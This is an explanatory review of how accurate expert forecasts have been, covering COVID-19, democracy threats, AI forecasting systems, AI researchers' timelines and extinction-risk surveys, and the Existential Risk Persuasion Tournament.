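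The experts' lead over numerate laypeople was smallest on UK deaths, which were in the news every day. The typical expert was wrong by a factor of 2.5 and the typical numerate layperson by a factor of 3.3, a difference that could be due to chance. On infections, which nobody could count directly, the factors were 3.2 and 8.0. On the worldwide death rate, they were 2.0 and 5.6. Knowledge apparently helped most when people had to infer a number that was not in the news. The two death-rate questions were also partly about an existing fact that scientists had not yet measured well.

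The evidence of overconfidence is weaker than the sample of 2,226 suggests, because every participant forecast the same four numbers. One surprise, such as a severe winter wave, could put an outcome outside most people's ranges. The outcomes also depend on each other, since the researchers estimated infections by dividing deaths by an estimated death rate. But studies covering many more questions also found overconfidence. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Lin and Bier of about 5,000 ranges, mostly from experienced professionals judging matters in their own fields. Each range was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, but in all 27 studies fewer than 90% of the ranges did.

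Epidemic specialists made the same mistake over much shorter periods. In mid-March 2020, 18 US experts in modelling infectious disease gave a combined 80% range of 10,500 to 81,500 reported US cases by March 29, but the actual figure was 139,061. Their range for US deaths by the end of the year, 195,000 to 1.2 million, was wide enough to include the official count of 379,705.

By early May the survey's organizers were also collecting forecasts from Metaculus users. The experts' median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 256,000, which was closer than the Metaculus users' median of 197,000. But IFP reports that Metaculus users beat a panel of experts overall on US cases and deaths by various dates.

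### Health professionals and practised forecasters

*Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) reports a forecasting contest that included both health professionals and practised forecasters. From January 2019 to March 2020, 562 volunteers answered 61 questions about 19 diseases, such as how many US states would report high flu activity. Just over half were public health professionals, and another 15% worked in other health fields. The forecasting company Hypermind also invited skilled traders from its prediction market, and 132 of them took part.

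The average participant scored no better than chance, 0.466 against 0.465 on what appears to be Brier's original 0-to-2 scale. The chance baseline was slightly harder to beat than usual because it excluded answers that events had already ruled out. The simple average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331. The best combination, which weighted people by past accuracy and used only recent forecasts, scored 0.245, better than any individual. Most of the volunteers knew something about health, and their forecasts evidently contained useful information, but it became visible only when combining the forecasts cancelled out their errors.

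The top ten gives a rough idea of which background helped more. People with a health background made up 69% of the participants and took seven of the ten places, about as many as expected if that background made no difference. Hypermind's practised forecasters made up 23% of the participants and took five places. The winner belonged to both groups, although only five of the 132 practised forecasters were public health professionals.

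Ten people are too few to settle the question. The unpublished analysis in Leech and Yagudin's review, in which forecasters beat experts by about 3%, came from this project. According to IFP, experts with forecasting experience did best. IFP adds that these experts had chosen to enter a forecasting contest, so the forecasters' lead over experts in general might be larger.

### Political scientists on American democracy

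Bright Line Watch, an academic project that monitors US democracy, has surveyed political scientists since 2017 and sometimes asks them how likely threats to democracy are. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little scored forecasts from four of these surveys on 69 events that would clearly be bad for democracy, such as election disputes leading to violence that killed more than 10 people. The experts gave the events an average probability of 45%, but 22% of the events happened. The gap was wider in October 2024, when the average probability was 44% and 11% of the events happened.

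These forecasts were consistently too high, which is a different error from the overconfidence in the COVID-19 survey, since overconfident forecasts can be wrong in either direction. Little calls this consistent overestimation pessimism, but the surveys included too few good or neutral events to test whether the experts overestimated the chance of bad outcomes in particular. They may have overestimated the chance of dramatic events of any kind, as Tetlock's specialists did when they overestimated how often the status quo would change.

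The table compares the experts' Brier scores with those of flat forecasts, which follow from the 22% base rate.

| Forecast | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Always "no" | 0.22 |
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Always 22% | 0.17 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, corrected for pessimism | 0.14 |
| Median of the experts, corrected for pessimism | 0.10 |

Individual experts were a little more accurate than chance but less accurate than a constant forecast of 22%. Their median forecast only matched the constant one, which was chosen with hindsight.

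Yet the experts were very good at distinguishing the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Of the 40 events to which the median expert gave less than 50%, only one happened, the indictment of President Biden's son Hunter. Of the 16 to which the median expert gave more than 75%, 13 happened. These figures imply that only about one of the 13 events given 50% to 75% happened, so a reader who took 60% to mean "more likely than not" would usually have been wrong.

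To use this pattern to correct the forecasts, Little fitted a smooth curve showing how often events had happened at each level of the experts' median forecast, then replaced each median with the curve's value. A median of 70% becomes 41%, and 50% becomes 14%, while very high forecasts hardly change. This reduced the median's Brier score from 0.17 to 0.10. The improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the curve appears to have been tested on the same events used to fit it.

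Subject knowledge was associated with better forecasts here. Specialists in American politics were the most accurate group and the least pessimistic, though they still overestimated the likelihood of the bad events by almost 20 percentage points. Respondents from outside political science's main subfields were the most pessimistic and only slightly better than chance. The quarter of experts who rated US democracy lowest also did little better than chance, so experts' general view of the country's condition seems to have influenced their forecasts as well. Little's analysis did not separate the two effects, and scholars of American politics might be more accurate partly because they are less pessimistic.

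### Political scientists, Metaculus and AI systems in 2026

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) applies the correction to new forecasts that 568 political scientists made in July 2026. It compares them with forecasts from Metaculus users and three AI forecasting systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. All the forecasts cover the same six questions, taken from a set about threats to US democracy that Metaculus has hosted since December 2025.

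The groups largely agreed on four of the six questions. They put the chance of a presidential suspension of habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court) in 2027 or 2028 at 4% to 11%, and the chance of an announced investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition politician at 46% to 61%. They disagreed about whether two or more losers of competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026. The corrected expert forecast was 14% and the Metaculus forecast was 17%, while the AI systems' forecasts ranged from 26% to 42%. They also disagreed about whether the administration would tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027 or 2028. Metaculus users put the chance at 45%, while the experts and AI systems put it at 11% to 24%.

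Nobody could say in August 2026 which group was more accurate, because all six questions were still open and four run to the end of 2028. The forecasts were also made weeks apart, Mantic's on June 16 and Metaculus's on August 11, according to Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026).

Some outcomes are known for the wider set of questions, which the political scientists were not asked in the July survey. By August, 11 of the 37 events tracked for 2025 and 2026 had happened, four of them before the questions opened. The 11 included the five events that Metaculus users had rated most likely, but also two that they had given chances of 7% and 13%.

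In both cases, AI systems had detected that the event had already happened. One question asked whether a senior military leader on active duty would join an election campaign. A former vice admiral had filed to run for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty, which counted under the question's rules. Preseen put the probability at 100% and FutureSearch at 99%, while Mantic put it at 24% and Metaculus users at 7%.

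These successes came more from searching the news and reading the rules than from predicting the future, and the same approach also produced doubtful results. Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, on evidence that Bright Line Watch considered insufficient. Metaculus users gave it 3%. The Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecasts were much closer together on questions about 2027 and 2028, whose outcomes could not have happened yet, with a correlation of 0.88 compared with 0.30 for 2025 and 2026.

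The correction for pessimism also depends on the future resembling the past. It lowers the experts' figures because only 22% of earlier events happened. By August 2026, about 30% of the events on the Metaculus list had happened, with more than four months to go. The two lists contain different events, so this does not prove that such events have become more common. But if they have, a correction based on calmer years would make forecasts that were about right too low.

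### Where knowledge helped and where a rule was enough

In these studies, the format of the question seems to matter less to accuracy than whether the past is a useful guide. The Forecasting Collaborative gave its scientists at least three years of monthly data for each statistic, and an average or a straight line captured most of what they could predict. In Tetlock's study, extrapolation models predicted more accurately than the experts, and simple rules again beat individual forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022.

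The COVID-19 questions also required numerical forecasts, but a simple rule would have been little use in April 2020. Cases could not keep doubling every few days, because the disease would have run out of people to infect within weeks, and assuming no change would have been just as wrong. Forecasters needed some idea of how epidemics slow down and how many cases go undetected, which experts had but most laypeople did not.

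Forecasting events such as those in the Bright Line Watch surveys takes both a base rate and expert knowledge. A flat forecast of 22% for every event gets the general level right but doesn't show which threats are serious. The experts ranked the threats mostly correctly but badly misjudged the general level, so the best forecast combined their ranking with the base rate. Where no record exists to base a correction on, a client can at least ask experts to rank a set of risks and look up separately how often such events happen.

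Discrete questions can also be easier simply because their answers are distinct. Sell and colleagues note that choosing the right interval for a case count is harder, because the neighbouring interval is often nearly as plausible. Three-quarters of their questions asked for such an interval, which may partly explain the average participant's poor score.

Experiments let researchers score forecasts of what a policy or treatment will cause, the kind of forecast Cochrane had argued experts would make well. In Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues' *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (2026), 127 economists and 6,200 German households predicted the results of a large experiment on education policy, and the economists were far more accurate. Vivalt and DellaVigna's *Forecasting Social Science* (2026) analysed a platform that collected 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results.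 Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the particular field did not improve accuracy, much as Tetlock's specialists had done no better than his generalists.

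## AI researchers' predictions of when machines will match people

For years the standard verdict on AI researchers' predictions came from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They concluded that experts' dates for human-level AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. The comparison with non-experts rests on a misread spreadsheet column, so it can't be treated as an AI counterpart to Tetlock's near-tie between specialists and generalists.

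### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave some kind of date for human-level AI, and Armstrong turned each of these into a single year. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, the stated year if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, and the median date if a source collected several experts' opinions.

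Armstrong and Sotala then calculated how many years away each prediction put AI. Twenty-one of the 62 predictions they counted as expert (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. They used "indistinguishable" to mean that the three bar charts looked alike, and they reported no statistical test.

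Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala apparently used a column recording how each prediction was justified. Its label "expert authority" meant that a prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgment. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on an expert's opinion could count as an expert. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake. By then, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) had repeated the general verdict that expert judgment on AI timelines is poor.

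Armstrong supplied new figures, grouped by the work people do. "AGI researchers" are people who work directly on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with the full range of human abilities.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

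The groups are small, but they seem to differ. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a similar pattern after a clean-up that removed duplicates and cut the 95 predictions to 65. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. The last two groups had only six people each.

The people working most directly on human-level AI agreed more with the futurists than with other AI researchers. This may reflect who chooses the work more than what they learned from it, because someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to spend a career on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies this as a plausible source of bias towards early dates. Another plausible source is that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Surveys gave dates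 about ten years later than public statements by similar people did.

### Why similar dates do not mean equal accuracy

Even with correct labels, the charts could not have shown who was more accurate, because they showed only how many years ahead each prediction was. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2030. One person says in 1990 that it is 40 years away and in 2010 that it is 20 years away, and is right both times. Another says 20 years in 1990 and 40 years in 2010, and is wrong by 20 years both times. The charts would show the same thing for both people: one 20-year prediction and one 40-year prediction. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge that experts might still be more accurate, but they took the similarity as a strong hint that both groups were guessing in the same way.

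The resemblance to failed predictions is even weaker evidence, because a collection of failed predictions will consist mostly of short-term ones, however good or bad the forecasters were. By 2012, a 1970 prediction that AI was 20 years away had failed, but one that it was 100 years away could not fail until 2070.

Early public predictions were also not typical of the field. All six pre-1980 predictions in AI Impacts' dataset put AI less than 30 years away. But in a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973, only 18% chose 20 years or less, and 44% chose 50 years or more.

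Only the disagreement among predictions still supports Armstrong and Sotala's case. Predictions often differed by 50 years, so whenever human-level AI arrives, many of the people who made them will have been wrong by decades. That is a good reason to distrust any one researcher's date, but it doesn't settle whether researchers as a group know something that others do not.

### Surveys from 2012 to 2024

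Surveys avoid some of the bias in public statements by asking people who would not otherwise have made a prediction. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and AI Impacts has run a much larger survey four times since 2016. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of matching people by the dates below.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
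| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The first row is not comparable with the rest. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts uses the same term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is much harder to achieve.

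Müller and Bostrom's sample was also unusual. It combined people from three conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted (one on the philosophy of AI and two on AGI), members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most cited AI authors. People from the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 responses. Of the 100 most cited authors, 29 replied, and their median date was 2050, ten years later than the AGI group's.

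AI Impacts instead wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at leading AI venues. It covered two conferences at first and six venues from 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

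With response rates this low, people who worry about AI might have been more likely to reply. Grace points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", that respondents received about $50, and that 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. The median risk estimate was still 5% among people who said they had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. The main results are therefore unlikely to be due to enthusiasts or worriers replying more often.

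Another weakness is that only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. Most were experts in some branch of machine learning who had rarely considered the question, and the survey took about 15 minutes. Tetlock's experts also answered quickly, but they were political professionals forecasting politics.

The newest edition dates from December 2024, although AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, reports that the survey team thinks it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, defined as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of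 intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought it already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. The two polls cannot show a trend, because this definition is easier to meet than AI Impacts' and the Cybernews sample is small.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. New evidence can justify a large revision, but a forecast that can shift by more than a decade in one product cycle was never precise. Anyone who planned around 2060 in the summer of 2022 was relying on a very uncertain estimate.

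### How much the wording changes the date

AI Impacts asked AI researchers about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" means that machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and "full automation of labor" means the same for every *occupation*. Both definitions concern what is feasible, so slow adoption by employers should not affect either forecast. In 2023, the researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

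These answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. If there is a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047, there should be at least a 50% chance that they will be able to do every occupation by then. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap. Respondents may think of a job as more than its tasks. The order of the questions may also matter, because the section on occupations first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a priest or a kindergarten teacher may well give a later date. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but it's hard to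 believe that this accounts for a gap of 69 years.

The gap narrowed to 56 years in the 2024 survey, which is still far too large for two descriptions of nearly the same thing.

The predictions also depend on whether respondents have to supply years or probabilities. Half of them gave the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. A person with settled beliefs would give the same curve either way. In 2023, the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away (about 2040) in the first group and 34 years away (about 2057) in the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

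The survey also allowed a third estimate, based on how long respondents had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance they thought the area had covered in that time. If ten years of work covered a third of the distance, the other two-thirds should take 20 more years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks and far below the 93 years for full automation. These projections extrapolate from the researchers' own impressions, and each covers only one person's area. AI as a whole would reach human-level performance only when the slowest area did.

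A reader could therefore justify taking 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 as the 2023 survey's prediction. The changes between editions are more reliable than the dates, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical. Even so, the estimate for full automation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then fell, while the other estimate barely changed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat the shift towards earlier dates as robust, but the precise dates as highly sensitive to definitions and methods.

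### Estimates of human extinction

The surveys' most quoted number is the chance that AI causes human extinction. In 2023 every respondent received a general question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as one of five outcomes. Each respondent also received one of three questions that were more direct.

| What the 2023 question asked about | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
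| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second question, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The answers to the third question look inconsistent with the answers to the second. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability cannot be higher than that of extinction from AI overall, yet the median estimate is twice as high. Tetlock found a similar inconsistency when people's probabilities for detailed scenarios of Canada's break-up added up to far more than 100%.

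The doubling is mostly due to rounding, though, because people tend to answer 5% or 10% and rarely anything in between. If the share of a group saying 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%, the median jumps from 5% to 10%. The answers to the two questions differ by only those four percentage points, and with 1,321 people answering one and 661 the other, that difference could be due to chance.

The median answer to the general extinction question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but researchers became only a little more worried by another measure. Across all three extinction questions, the share who gave at least a 10% chance rose from about 47% to 51%.

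The choice of respondents affects the results more than these differences in wording. Müller and Bostrom asked about an "extremely bad" outcome, with "existential catastrophe" in brackets, and reported an average probability of 18%. The average was 24% at the AGI conferences and 18% at the philosophy conference, but 8% among the most cited authors and 6% in the Greek association. The overall figure therefore mainly reflects how many respondents came from the AGI conferences.

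Results from other surveys of published researchers also vary. Grace and colleagues cite one from 2019 in which the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, and in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100. A University College London team surveyed over 4,000 researchers, and one of its members, Karanam, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the results suggest they are not. This need not contradict AI Impacts, because someone can put the risk at 5% and still be more concerned about disinformation. The London survey also had a response rate of only 4%.

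No wording covers extinction alone. "Severe disempowerment" could include a world in which people live comfortably but no longer make the important decisions, and Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the answers.

A quarter of the 2024 respondents put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, argues that this spread leaves outsiders no expert consensus to trust. Grace answers this kind of objection in a news story, reproduced in Jimmys Post's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, by saying that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" matters more than the exact percentage. She is right to the extent that the surveys show that not everyone who understands AI dismisses the danger. But they cannot show that 10% is closer to the truth than 1%, because no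 one has a track record of predicting extinction.

### Which milestones came early and which came late

Some of the surveys' narrower forecasts can be scored. In 2016 AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to do a list of specific tasks, and AI can now do a number of them or their predicted dates have passed. If the dates to which respondents gave a 50% chance were well calibrated, AI would become able to do about half of the tasks before those dates and half after.

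| Task in the 2016 survey | 50% date | What happened | Forecast was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beat the best players on new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by 2019 | Too early |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | About right |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by 2022 | Too early |
| Write simple Python programs from a description | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years late |
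| Write a high-school history essay that earns a good grade | 2026 | 2022–23 | 3 to 4 years late |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 | 25 years late |

In the table, the poker date refers to Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player games. The Python date refers to OpenAI's Codex, and the essay date to ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4. The Putnam date refers to DeepSeekMath-V2, which scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best human score was 90. Other tasks are hard to score. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II in 2019, three years before the date the survey predicted, but the task was to beat the best players from a video of the screen, and AlphaStar neither beat the best players nor played from video.

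Respondents to the 2023 survey were again cautious about mathematics. They expected AI to produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem around the middle of the century, about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. AI improved quickly at competition mathematics, at least. Grace and colleagues note that DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, nine months after the survey. Respondents also gave a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch or fine-tune a language model on its own, and AI agents could do both kinds of work by 2026.

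Researchers predicted dates that were too late for code, writing and especially mathematics, and too early for at least some tasks that involve physical dexterity or unfamiliar games. The errors on software are larger, and they are the ones that matter for the headline dates, because language models moved those dates forward.

However, looking only at tasks that AI has already mastered exaggerates how late the predicted dates were. It includes a task predicted for 2050 that AI mastered in 2025, but leaves out one predicted for 2050 that AI will not master until 2075. Checking only forecasts whose dates have passed creates the opposite bias, because it leaves out the task mastered 25 years early. The table mixes forecasts selected in these two ways, and its six tasks are too few for a calibration score. The tasks are also related, since three of them depended on large language models.

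How accurate the forecasts look also depends on when they are checked. Grace and colleagues could compare 18 tasks across surveys, and later respondents gave later dates than the 2016 group for 15 of them. A reviewer in early 2022 might fairly have concluded that AI researchers were too optimistic. Part of the shift to later dates comes from the method, because the survey kept tasks on its list even if AI could already do them, and the fitted curves cannot put a date in the past. In January 2024 Grace and colleagues thought the 2016 survey had done a "fairly good job" on milestones, while Émile Torres, a critic of the survey, said that many AI experts had no good track record. The mathematics results since then have strengthened Torres's point, but researchers now look too cautious, whereas Torres had warned of inflated expectations and another slump in AI.

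The forecasts for human-level AI itself can hardly be scored yet. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance by 2022, and respondents to the 2023 survey gave 10% by 2027. Events given a well-calibrated 10% chance fail to happen nine times out of ten, so if human-level AI does not arrive by the date given, that is only weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy.

### Do the findings on political experts carry over?

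Grace and colleagues cite Tetlock's work as a reason for caution and describe their respondents as experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting". Whether his results apply to these respondents depends on what makes expert judgment reliable.

The best-known answer comes from Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist famous for documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied the successful intuitions of firefighters. In 2009 they set out to explain their disagreement and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict the outcome, and if the expert has had the chance to learn those cues through practice with prompt feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, while stock pickers get plenty of feedback but work in an environment with too little regularity.

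Armstrong and Sotala applied these conditions, along with a longer list from other research on expertise, to predictions of human-level AI. Predicting human-level AI met almost none of them. The task is unique and hard to break into parts, and no researcher has ever seen human-level AI arrive and compared the date with a forecast. The only condition it clearly met was that people expect some errors. This argument does not depend on the mislabelled spreadsheet, and it is stronger than any argument from the data.

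Researchers have a much better chance of learning to forecast short-range questions than long-range ones. A machine-learning researcher who changes a training method often learns within days whether the model improved, and benchmark results come out every few weeks. Researchers can also learn from regularities such as "scaling laws", which describe how a model's errors fall as developers add computing power and data. Sarma and colleagues think that these laws and the trends in computing power are useful for prediction. Leech and Yagudin also suspect that expertise helps more in forecasting machine learning than in forecasting politics. Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled judgment, researchers could be good at predicting next year's test scores but poor at predicting the year in which machines outdo people at everything.

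Even experts' short-range predictions have to be checked against results. In a 2025–26 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the best AI to reach 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

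Sceptics argue that building AI and forecasting it are different skills. A researcher's job is to make one method work, but the arrival date of human-level AI also depends on how much money investors provide, how many chips factories can make, what governments forbid and whether someone finds a missing idea. Training in machine learning covers few of these. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which takes a predictable amount of work and money, from progress by "insight", which does not. Experts can estimate grind fairly well, as they do when scheduling a video game. To show how hard insight is to predict, they cite the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century mathematical conjecture, and observe that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved.

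Technical knowledge can also mislead, because someone who works on a problem every day sees everything that does not yet work and may expect those obstacles to last longer than they will. This would explain why researchers put competition mathematics decades away, though it is only a guess. The direction of the errors is also evidence against applying Tetlock's findings directly to AI researchers. His specialists overestimated how often the status quo would change, but AI researchers underestimated change in software and mathematics, so correcting their forecasts in the way his results suggest would have made them worse.

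AI experts also differ among themselves, so their forecasts can't be tested as those of a single group. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading AI companies about explosive growth from AI that improves itself. Company staff see unreleased models and internal results. They have also chosen to work, often for very high pay, at companies whose value depends on rapid progress. Both facts would lead them to expect faster progress, but only their access to unreleased work would make their forecasts more accurate.

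AI Impacts surveyed only AI researchers about the milestones, so its results cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations. The researchers' forecast for the Putnam competition was poor, at 25 years too late, but superforecasters or members of the public might have done worse by predicting 2070.

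## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and AI experts gave probabilities for the same AI results, a comparison that AI Impacts' surveys lack. Participants also estimated the chance that threats such as AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change would kill much or all of humanity by 2100. The two groups were about equally accurate on the first questions to be resolved, but the experts put the chance of human extinction from AI eight times as high as the superforecasters did.

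### Who took part and what earned money

The people who later formed the Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological threats, 12 on nuclear weapons, nine on climate and 15 on long-run risks to humanity in general. Published summaries disagree on which group numbered 80, but these counts by field add up to 80 experts.

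The organizers looked for experts at existential-risk organizations, university departments and company laboratories, and also advertised on blogs and Twitter. They selected the applicants with the most expertise. The experts were not a representative sample of their fields, because they had all volunteered to spend months discussing existential risk.

Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the organizers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and that everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. The tournament had 59 questions by that paper's count and 172 by the Forecasting Research Institute's, presumably because many questions covered several dates.

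Rewarding accuracy was harder than in an ordinary tournament. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run indicators are hard to find. No one could receive a prize for correctly predicting extinction either. The organizers therefore rewarded accuracy only for forecasts about dates up to 2030. For later dates, they paid the people who best predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say. They also gave prizes for written explanations that helped others forecast better.

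### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles.

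The experts' tie is a better result than the one in Tetlock's main study, where specialists tied with professionals from other fields. In this tournament, experts chosen for their credentials tied with people chosen for their past accuracy.

A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put a typical member of the sample at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Tetlock's undergraduates also did poorly. However, the tournament participants had months to think, colleagues to argue with and money at stake, so effort probably explains some of the gap.

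Individual participants did not beat the no-change baseline or trend extrapolation. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change baseline, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

### Why the simple rules did so well

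Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events, none of which happened. Knowledge improves scores very little on such questions. If an event has a 2% chance, always answering "no" gives an expected Brier score of 0.0200, and forecasting exactly 2% gives 0.0196, an improvement of only 0.0004. Overestimating the chance at 10% worsens the expected score by about 0.006. When the event doesn't happen, "no" gets a perfect score of zero, slightly better than the 2% forecast.

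Other questions concerned quantities that change slowly. If the share of a country's power that comes from solar and wind has grown by about 1 percentage point a year, give or take 0.3, extending the trend in a straight line will usually miss next year's figure by a few tenths of a point. A forecaster who knows about a new subsidy can improve on that only by correctly judging how much the subsidy will affect the share and how soon.

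So the participants failed to beat the rules partly because these questions left little room to do so. A rule that always predicts no change would score perfectly on human extinction every year until extinction happened, but it would be useless as a warning system.

### Experts leaned towards faster change in AI and climate technology

The tie between experts and superforecasters did not hold for questions about AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY has reading-comprehension questions about long texts.

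| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

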